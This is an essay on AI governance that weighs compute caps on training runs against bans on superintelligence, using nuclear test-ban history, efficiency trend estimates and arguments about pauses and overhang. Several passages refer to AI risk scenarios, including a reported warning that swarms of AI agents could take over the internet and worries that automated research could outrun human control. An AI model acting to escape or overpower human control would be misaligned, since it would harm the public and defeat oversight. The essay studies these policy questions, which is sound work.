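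If this is right, some of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was a few old discoveries becoming more valuable as companies built larger models. A cap would stop that increase in value. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the paper's figures to estimate the effect. It calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, or about 3.5-fold per year, but would have risen only 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold per year, if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. After three years at the lower rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would match one of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 2.7 × 10^25 calculated above.

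Even the lower rate comes mostly from the invention of the Transformer. Without another discovery as important, progress under a fixed cap could be slower still.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea with a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and "min" means whichever is smaller. Suppose a cap holds T at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 adds nothing, because the runs are too small to use the better algorithms. Under this formula, progress beneath a cap would eventually stop.

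A cap might not work this well. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above about 10^18 FLOP, so their results for large models depend on extending a curve across several powers of ten. MIRI's cap is also about 75 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023, so developers at the cap would keep nearly all the advantages of existing methods and lose only further growth in those advantages.

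Researchers may also have found methods that favor large runs because they were working on large runs, a possibility raised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This matters for a cap because, if 10^24 FLOP were the legal maximum everywhere, every ambitious laboratory would look for methods that work best at that scale.

Better data might help small runs too. Ho thinks that data accounts for much of the measured gain, as companies have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often artificial text. He notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues did not test whether data accounts for the gain.

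Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction for scale is small if a company compares its methods from one year to the next. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it also triples its training compute, and 2.5 times when it doesn't. In this example, a cap would slow progress but not end it. Over three years, the gains would compound to about 16-fold under the cap instead of 37-fold.

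### Improving models without larger training runs

Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a cap on new training runs does not cover.

One way AI could keep improving under a cap on training compute is for models to compute for longer when they answer. Aguirre's limit on operation was meant to address this. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 depend on this extra computation. Epoch AI has estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

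Longer answers cost money, but the cost is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. The world's capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Neither trend requires larger training runs, although a cap would remove some of the demand for new chips.

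*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that long computation may be less of a loophole than it seems. A model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute needs a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring under MIRI's plan. A model that needs only a few chips to be dangerous would be much harder to control.

Developers could also keep training an existing model. MIRI's draft limits this to 10^23 FLOP, but as with the main cap, developers could do more within the limit as training became more efficient. Anthropic has informally estimated that this kind of training becomes three times as efficient each year, though Ho notes that the company gave no reasoning. After two years at that rate, 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much as 9 × 10^23 did at the start. DeepSeek used several times 10^23 FLOP to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, so a developer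 might by then be able to repeat that step legally.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT while using 3 percent of the compute. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the stronger one. MIRI's agreement would leave today's largest models in use, so their outputs could help train much smaller ones within the cap.

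Distillation can probably advance AI only so far. Ho explains that it lets developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute but doesn't give them access to higher levels. Under a worldwide cap, it would help new models catch up with the strongest old ones, but developers would need other methods to surpass them. The formula for effective compute doesn't account for this limit. If much of the measured gain comes from distillation, the formula will overstate how far capped models could advance beyond the existing frontier, though not necessarily how fast they would reach it.

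### AI systems that do the research

The formula also treats g as constant, but AI could make it rise. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. In November METR, which tests AI models, reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimization tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a smaller change among people working on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, who completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

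A cap on new training would leave companies free to use existing models for research, and to run more copies of them as chips improve. Suppose efficiency rose threefold in the first year of a cap, sixfold in the second and twelvefold in the third. The total gain would be 216-fold, eight times as much as if efficiency had risen threefold each year.

A shortage of compute might limit this effect. Automated researchers would need chips for experiments, as human researchers do. If the best methods work only in large runs, a cap would also keep anyone from testing or using them lawfully. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide their work and combine the results. Ho doubts that automated research would lead to an explosion in AI progress, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about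 15 percent. Davidson thinks the need for larger runs is probably not a serious obstacle to an explosion.

If Davidson is right, a fixed cap could lose most of its effect within months of full automation. Larsen and Dean point out that a plan to slow AI development has to reduce an input, such as training compute, experiments or labor, or make companies use these inputs less efficiently. A training cap directly reduces only training compute.

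### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they don't think a training cap would be enough without it.

Scher and colleagues worry partly about steady progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall to less than one H100 after three years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. They doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

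Progress can come suddenly. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Officials who planned to lower the cap gradually might have little warning of another discovery like that. An entirely different approach to AI might also need so little compute that a cap would hardly affect it.

Research limits would have to work especially well for small training runs, since nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI calls this a second gamble, that no secret research would make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks even 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, and the commenter argues that a rule against runs that small would be impractical to enforce.

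In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is plausible if efficiency is rising tenfold a year or faster. If it is rising twofold a year, governments would have much longer and could lower the cap a few times before it began to affect ordinary computers.

The paper by Gundlach and colleagues weakens the case for restricting research. Forethought argues that if most improvements in methods depend on large training runs, a hard cap would slow progress more than MIRI assumed, and a research ban would be less necessary. Forethought thinks this dependence is also likely in the later stages of training, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

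Forethought also argues that research limits would work poorly without a cap. As training runs grow, methods that depend on scale become so useful that researchers can hardly overlook them. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. So research limits may depend on a cap more than the reverse.

### What research limits would cost

A research prohibition would affect many more activities than a compute cap. Scher and colleagues say it might later extend to other approaches to AI. The prohibition would also cover methods for splitting one training run across many small clusters, which a developer could use to exceed the cap without gathering many chips in one place.

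Enforcing the prohibition would mean monitoring people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would track them and interview them about their work, and might notice if several leading researchers disappeared into a secret program. Researchers could avoid this by moving to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments would also have to convince each other that they had no secret programs, which might require access to classified research.

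Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track researchers and control AI infrastructure. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power even more, but this will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. They also reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That shows such restrictions are possible, though nuclear weapons research is much easier to separate from ordinary science than research on better ways to train neural networks is.

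Automated research would make enforcement harder still, since officials can learn little from interviews and travel records about work done by software. They would have to monitor what people used existing models for. MIRI's plan is meant to avoid this by stopping development before models can automate research, but if models already lead a quarter of one company's research, there may be little time left to do that.

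### Reduced-yield tests and small training runs

AI researchers work much as weapons designers did when they tested warheads at reduced yield. The researchers try a method in small training runs, measure how the results change with compute, and use the trend to predict how a large model would perform.

Both kinds of prediction are least reliable for unfamiliar designs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the most valuable AI methods may look unimpressive in small runs, so a compute cap could keep researchers from recognizing some of them. Either kind of cap therefore favors improvements to existing designs.

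Under the 1974 treaty, designers could apply what they learned from small tests to warheads too powerful to test at full yield. A compute cap would be stricter, because developers could not lawfully train the larger models they had designed with the help of small runs.

But a small training run can do harm in a way that a small nuclear test cannot, because it leaves a working model. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and that the parameters of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Runs at a fixed cap could produce more capable models every year. If one turned out to be dangerous, governments could lower the cap for future runs, but they could not reliably confirm that every copy of the model was gone.

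## The political case for a compute cap and for a prohibition

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve, but it could still be the better choice if governments would accept it and refuse anything stronger. Supporters of a cap say it would not affect most AI and could take effect before anyone builds a dangerous system. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say that a law should name what it aims to prevent, and that setting a compute limit means approving everything below it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has argued for both a cap and a ban.

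### Miotti's move from a cap to a ban

Before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) asked governments to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Miotti described this limit as around the size of ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4. The cap would have stopped the leading companies from training models as large as their best ones. Only MAGIC, the proposed international institution, would have been allowed to exceed it.

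The treaty draft in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) starts the cap at the same number. A separate paragraph of the same article bans human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, however little compute they take, so Miotti's cap came with a ban from the beginning. The draft calls its compute thresholds "imperfect proxies" and has governments review them at least once a year.

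By 2026 the call for a prohibition no longer included a compute limit. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution" and specifies no amount of compute. Miotti repeated the demand that September in TIME, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), and urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot." *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of his group, ControlAI, also calls for a ban without specifying an amount of compute.

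Miotti's main goal is still to prevent superintelligence that nobody can control, but the emphasis and some of the terms have changed. The 2023 ban covered even AI that merely equals people, while the 2026 essay is about systems vastly more capable than people. In 2023 Miotti wanted MAGIC to work out how to control such systems and eventually build them. The 2026 essay proposes no such institution and says no technical solution is in sight.

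A ban on superintelligence sounds more absolute than a compute cap, but at first it would disrupt companies less. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid them from training successors to most of their current products, while a ban would probably allow those products and their next versions. Far more people and businesses depend on large models now than in 2023, which may help explain why the emphasis has shifted from a cap to a ban.

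Compute is still part of the 2026 plan. Miotti would enforce the ban by monitoring the supply of advanced chips and data centers that use as much power as small cities. Governments would still have to decide how big a data center or training run should concern them.

### The case for a cap

Miotti's main political argument in 2023 was that a cap would spare nearly everyone, because the vast majority of AI development, including useful work such as cancer detection, needed far less than 10^24 FLOP. That argument depends on the level of the cap and the date. About a year later, DeepSeek exceeded 10^24 FLOP with a model that anyone could download. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would restrain very few developers.

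A government can also apply a cap before a dangerous system exists, because an official enforcing it only has to know how large a training run will be. Miotti contrasted this with "responsible scaling" policies, under which companies promise to test their models and take precautions if the results are alarming. He objected that these policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and that nobody has a complete list of dangers to test for. A company could drop its policy if it thought a competitor was being reckless.

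One objection to a compute cap is that compute is a crude measure of danger. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) accept that most simple limits are imperfect proxies for risk. They would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, such as a rule that a company must not create more than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by independent assessors. They admit that such estimates are subjective, which makes this rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A compute cap tracks risk less accurately, but officials would find it harder to manipulate.

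A cap is also attractive because governments can adjust it. They can lower it if AI turns out to be more dangerous than they thought, or raise it, which Finke calls a straightforward way to relax an agreement. This could help persuade governments that disagree about the danger to join, because each can hope that later reviews will favor its view. But the parties to the 1974 treaty never lowered their cap, though they could have. Lowering a compute cap would be harder still if companies had already bought the chips for training runs that the lower cap would forbid.

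Supporters also say that a cap requires less of firms and governments. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is fairly pessimistic overall but more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could similarly approve or refuse projects while companies continued to compete and keep their secrets.

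Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. They suggest several methods:

- For a temporary pause, companies could have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- A longer-lasting rule might require at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety work that the companies publish.
- Alternatively, companies could use AI models for AI research only if those models had finished training at least nine months earlier.

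None of these rules sets a maximum size for a training run. If speed and low cost are the main attractions, they support several kinds of limit, not just a compute cap.

A cap as low as MIRI's would also ask more of the leading companies, at least at first, than a ban on superintelligence.

### Whether a cap would license a race

Critics of the 1974 test treaty said it made smaller tests respectable. In AI, campaigners have mostly directed this complaint at voluntary policies. Miotti quoted the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who invented "clean coal."

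The same objection applies to a legal cap, which a company could treat as approval for any run just below it. Its competitors would have a reason to use all the compute they were allowed and to look for methods that got more out of that compute. Politicians who passed the cap could tell voters they had dealt with superintelligence, and might find it harder to return to the subject two years later.

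A ban avoids giving this kind of approval. The AI researcher Connor Leahy told Canadian members of parliament that publicly acknowledging the risks was a first step toward "stigmatizing and potentially outlawing" superintelligence (testimony on openparliament.ca). A kind of machine is easier to stigmatize than a number of arithmetic operations. A scientist might refuse on principle to help build superintelligence, but would probably not refuse to work on a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

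Miotti's treaty draft sensibly combines a compute cap with a ban on AGI at any scale, so no company could claim that staying under the cap entitled it to build AGI. The draft would also regulate developers from 10^21 FLOP upward, so staying under the cap would not exempt them from supervision. The drawback is that governments would have to define AGI as well as measure compute.

Carlsmith argues more generally that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, because the first years of extra safety research are probably the most valuable. A cap that provided those years might be worth having even if it reduced the pressure for a ban. No government has yet enforced a cap on training compute, so the fear that one would satisfy the public is based on analogies, including the one with nuclear tests.

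### The case for a ban

Signatories of the October 2025 statement against superintelligence often object to building it at any scale. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore supports the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but calls superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary." A compute cap cannot separate the two, because a large medical model and a step toward superintelligence might need the same amount of training compute.

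A ban is also easier to explain. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Miotti argues for banning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. A voter can understand that without knowing what a FLOP is, and can notice if a politician proposes an exception. Schelling gave a similar reason for thinking that "no gas" was an easier rule to keep than "some gas."

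Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks governments could agree to ban superintelligence because none of them would gain from a technology that nobody can control. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary published by the defence research institute RUSI, he argues that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it globally.

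This shared interest exists only if governments believe the warning. Carlsmith gives the example of a race between two countries, where the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and you might well prefer to wait.

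In this example, both countries can settle on going slowly without sacrificing their own interests. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would use different numbers and might rush whatever its rival did. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some countries might do this. It answers that a treaty would need strict monitoring and enforcement, as a treaty containing a compute cap would.

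### Defining what to ban

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so legislators have to describe it in advance. Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill focus on this problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill's sponsors want to ban. This objection is strongest against the bill's rule on precursors and weaker against a ban limited to systems that far exceed human ability, though under such a ban officials might recognize a violation too late.

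To act earlier, officials need something they can measure before a system is finished. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) therefore proposes banning large-scale training and restricting research, as in MIRI's agreement.

A ban on superintelligence probably needs a compute cap to enforce it, at least while superintelligence requires a lot of compute. The ban would still be useful because it would establish the cap's purpose and give officials a reason to lower the cap or use a different measure if developers found a way around it.

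Under the 2025 statement, governments could lift the ban once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove that without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks the ban would therefore lead governments to create an official institution to build it, giving an already powerful group of states control over the technology. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence."

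Miotti's MAGIC was an institution of this kind. An exemption also makes a ban harder to defend, because if nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely, neither does an official laboratory. One possible answer to Ball is to prove mathematically that a system is safe before running it. Finke describes a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithm from a trained model and check it against formal safety requirements, but nobody has done this for a frontier model. Supporters could also accept Ball's premise and argue that the ban should therefore last indefinitely, though some of the statement's signatories might not have agreed to that.

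*It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall, recommends regulation and better security instead of a ban.

### What restraint would cost

Any effective limit delays the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Carlsmith describes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about people alive today. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, each year of delay means that some of them die before they can benefit. Bostrom concludes that, for their sake, even a well-managed slowdown should last at most a few years. This can hold even if superintelligence would at first be 99 percent likely to kill everyone, because the best length of delay depends on how quickly that risk falls.

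Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 percent, based on roughly 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. The yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilization might be 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

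Carlsmith thinks safety researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. It also counts against a very strict condition for lifting a ban, since at some point another year of research may reduce the danger too little to justify the wait. But the calculation assumes that governments can start and stop a slowdown sensibly, which Carlsmith admits is far from reality.

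Carlsmith's biggest practical worry is concentrated power. Countries that distrust each other would need a way to approve new AI projects, and inspectors who examined a project's safety might leak its methods to a rival. Governments might respond by sharing their secrets or combining their projects, which would leave a few people in control of the most powerful AI. Some governments might instead want one country to enforce the limit through military dominance.

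A compute cap has the advantage that inspectors can count chips and hours without studying a developer's methods. This advantage shrinks if the cap comes with limits on research, as in MIRI's proposed agreement. A ban based on capability would require more intrusive inspection from the start.

Carlsmith also thinks that advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian states catch up with democracies. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it would no longer apply if they took the lead.

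### Who supports what in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing it. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

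The employees asked for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to use it yet. That probably helped attract people who would have disagreed about a cap or a ban.

The companies' leaders went further in September. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had just left Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow.

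*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Their agreement is significant, but it is not support for a ban. Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast" after a slowdown, and Miotti quotes Altman describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. It is also easy to favor a slowdown that binds competitors equally. A few days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the idea into practice would be harder.

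President Trump dismissed the concerns as exaggerated and blamed them on "very negative forces," according to The Times of Israel. His opposition matters more than the executives' support if a limit needs a new federal law or a treaty.

The movement for a ban has grown mainly among legislators and campaigners. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban, so the count may include some who would accept less than a ban.

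On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham did not propose outlawing superintelligence or capping compute, though his principle resembles a ban in declaring something unacceptable. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

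The AI Futures Project takes a position between the companies and the campaigners. Its researchers want to delay superintelligence until 2040 but do not think anyone can prevent it forever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

| Who | What they want | Cap or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Neither |
| Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Slower progress | Neither |
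| Lifland and colleagues | A pause, then limits on how companies use compute or AI models, and later a limit on risk | Caps, but not on training compute |
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary limit of 10^25 operations | Both |
| Miotti and Browne | An international ban on superintelligence | Ban |
| Burnham | An international agreement that humans keep control | Neither |

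No one in the table wants a compute cap as the only lasting limit. The campaigners who most fear superintelligence now usually ask for a ban, and those who favor a gradual slowdown tend to propose other measures. A compute cap appears mostly as a means of enforcement or a temporary step.

### What the polls show

An AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of US adults think AI is developing too fast. The result does not show whether they prefer a cap or a ban. Some might want neither and be satisfied if companies slowed down voluntarily.

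Older polls asked about more specific measures. Miotti reports two from 2023:

| Poll | Position | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, United States | Prefer "slowing down the development of AI" (8 percent preferred speeding it up) | 82% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain | The government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities" | 74% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain | Support a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI | 78% |

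The British question about superhuman capabilities comes closest to a ban, and nearly three-quarters of people agreed. But slightly more supported a watchdog, which could just as well enforce a cap, so people may have been approving of restraint in general. ControlAI, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for strict limits and may have chosen questions that favored them. The poll is also three years old, and many more people have used AI since.

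Support for either a ban or a cap could fall once people heard about its possible downsides, such as slower medical research. Support for a cap could also fall because few people know whether 10^24 FLOP is a lot. A fairer test would describe both limits and their likely downsides to the same people and ask them to choose. An international agreement would also need support well beyond the United States and Britain, and Finke notes that data on public opinion is sparse in most other countries.

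## How caps, moratoriums and pauses end

The first American-Soviet testing moratorium ended in 1961 with the most powerful series of nuclear tests up to that time. The 150-kiloton cap has been in use since 1976. If the form of the limit explains the difference, that is a good argument for capping AI training instead of pausing it. But the two limits also differed in how much each government wanted to run the tests it banned.

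### The 1958–61 moratorium

In early 1958, just after a major series of tests, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States did the same. That August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year on similar terms, and the Soviets said they would not test for as long as the West didn't. Eisenhower extended the offer to the end of 1959, then let it lapse because he worried the United States might need to test again. He promised to announce any resumption in advance.

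Neither superpower tested for the next 20 months, although no moratorium was formally in effect. But the Soviet promise not to test depended on what "the West" did, and France set off its first bomb in February 1960. Moscow called the French test a cover for Western testing.

On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, which took American officials completely by surprise, and the tests began the next day. It carried out 30 atmospheric explosions in 60 days, so it must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. According to the National Academies, American experts judged that the device used in the largest explosion, at 57 megatons, was a reduced-yield version of a 100-megaton bomb.

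The United States was less ready. It resumed testing within two weeks, but its first tests were small underground explosions, meant mainly as a political response. Its full series in the Pacific began only in the spring of 1962. Because the Soviet Union had prepared during the halt, it had a head start of more than half a year.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to be caught unprepared again, so one of the four safeguards they obtained in 1963 was a commitment to keep the resources needed to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Such readiness protects a government against a surprise, but it also makes a halt easier to abandon. A rival may also be unable to distinguish it from preparation to cheat.

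Moratoriums can end better than this. The ones that Moscow and Washington began in 1991 and 1992 led to the 1996 treaty.

A ban can also have an expiry date. The full ban that Carter's negotiators discussed in the late 1970s would reportedly have lasted only three years. The expiry date made the ban easier to negotiate because it let the Soviet Union postpone its demand that China and France join, and it reassured American officers who thought they might need reliability tests later. But the two sides never agreed on what would happen after the three years. The United States wanted to renegotiate the treaty and ratify it again, while the Soviet Union wanted only to review and renew it. Some American officials wanted to commit in advance to resuming tests.

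### Observing a cap that nobody had ratified

The 1974 treaty at first went unratified for ordinary political reasons. Nixon resigned a month after signing it. Ford did not want a Senate debate during his 1976 election campaign, and Carter did not want to endanger more important treaties for a marginal one that both sides were already honoring. Each government said it would respect the cap as long as the other did, a commitment no firmer than the promises of 1958. Ifft finds it bizarre that they made this commitment without the promised exchange of test-site data.

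Accusations of cheating began almost immediately. The Heritage Foundation's 1984 critique, *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, made the most careful case. In 1977 Carter's government had changed how it allowed for the rock under the Soviet test site, which cut its yield estimates in half. Within a year, the signals from the site nearly doubled. Both sets of signals passed through the same rock, so analysts could compare them without knowing the rock's exact effect. Either the later tests were about 300 kilotons, or the earlier ones had been only about 75. Heritage did not believe the Soviet Union would have kept its tests to half the permitted yield for almost three years.

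Soviet compliance with the cap is plausible. Soviet designers had hurried to finish their large tests before it took effect and may have had little left to try near the limit, and American experts later lowered their estimates of Soviet yields. But at the time nobody could establish whether the Soviets were complying. In January 1984 Reagan reported to Congress that some Soviet tests were likely violations, though he admitted that the evidence was ambiguous, and the United States continued to observe the cap.

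The uncertainty may have helped the cap survive. A single confirmed explosion breaks a moratorium, but while the cap was in force, a suspicious reading led only to arguments about geology. The two governments had also already agreed to excuse one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

### Whether it lasted because it was a cap

Both sides gave up little by accepting the cap, as the new warheads of the 1980s showed. Reagan's government wanted more new weapons and believed that Moscow was probably cheating, but it never considered larger tests valuable enough to justify abandoning the limit.

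Other testing limits suggest that cost mattered more than form:

| Limit | What it stopped | Demand for the forbidden tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958–61 | All tests | High, with large new designs waiting | Collapsed after almost three years |
| Cap since 1976 | Weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Low, after a rush to finish the large ones | Still in force |
| American halt since 1992 | All nuclear test explosions | Low, after the Cold War and with a large program to replace testing | Still holding after 34 years |

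The American halt forbids far more than the cap does and is still holding, so a limit can last without being a cap. These are only three cases, and the end of the Cold War affected much more than testing.

Still, the cap caused little disruption, partly because it limited tests without banning them. The laboratories kept their staff and most of their program, so they did not build up years of untried designs as they had by 1961. The burst of large tests came before the cap took effect, not after it ended.

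A cap on AI training would not necessarily be as easy to accept as the 1976 cap on nuclear test yields. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the training runs that the leading companies most want to do, which makes it more like the 1958 moratorium on testing.

### What a pause would store up

A common argument against pausing AI is that a pause would only delay progress. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, says there is an "overhang" when leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they were willing and allowed to. It suggests measuring the overhang in powers of ten of training compute.

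Chips are the most obvious thing to accumulate during a pause, because factories would keep making them and companies would keep buying them to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues, who suggest a pause as a stopgap, warn that companies might also use the pause to generate training data for later. Researchers could keep finding better methods with small experiments or on paper. As soon as the pause ended, a company could use all of this in one very large training run.

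In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much of a pause this would cancel. The paper models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed, so compute growth alone doubles the pace of research every year.

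Suppose that a laboratory pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes at full speed. In Gan's model, the finishing date T, in months, follows from:

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1 ≈ 3.83

This gives T ≈ 23 months, so a year's pause delays the result by only about five months. The work takes 11 months after the pause, instead of the 18 it would have taken without one.

In Gan's model, this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing from it, because people afterward spend less time exposed to each dangerous system along the way. A similar pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, since the world then spends the year with a more dangerous system. Both results assume that a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. Anyone worried about overhang will probably reject that assumption,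 and Gan accepts that the early pause could add risk if the assumption is wrong.

Catching up may also be harder than the formula implies. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Companies coming out of a pause would have the chips for a huge run but no recent practice with large runs.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks for precedents and concludes that there are none. The Soviet tests of 1961 seem to be at least a partial precedent, although the Soviet Union had saved up only designs and preparations. After a pause, AI companies would also have far more computing power than when they stopped.

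*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would expect a jump when a pause ends, and might therefore keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. Waiting longer would make the jump larger, which would give them more reason to keep waiting.

### Why a cap stores up chips too

A cap on training runs does not stop anyone from buying chips. Under MIRI's cap, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could finish the largest run allowed in about half an hour, at the rate Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. If governments dropped the cap, the same company could finish a run a thousand times larger in about three weeks.

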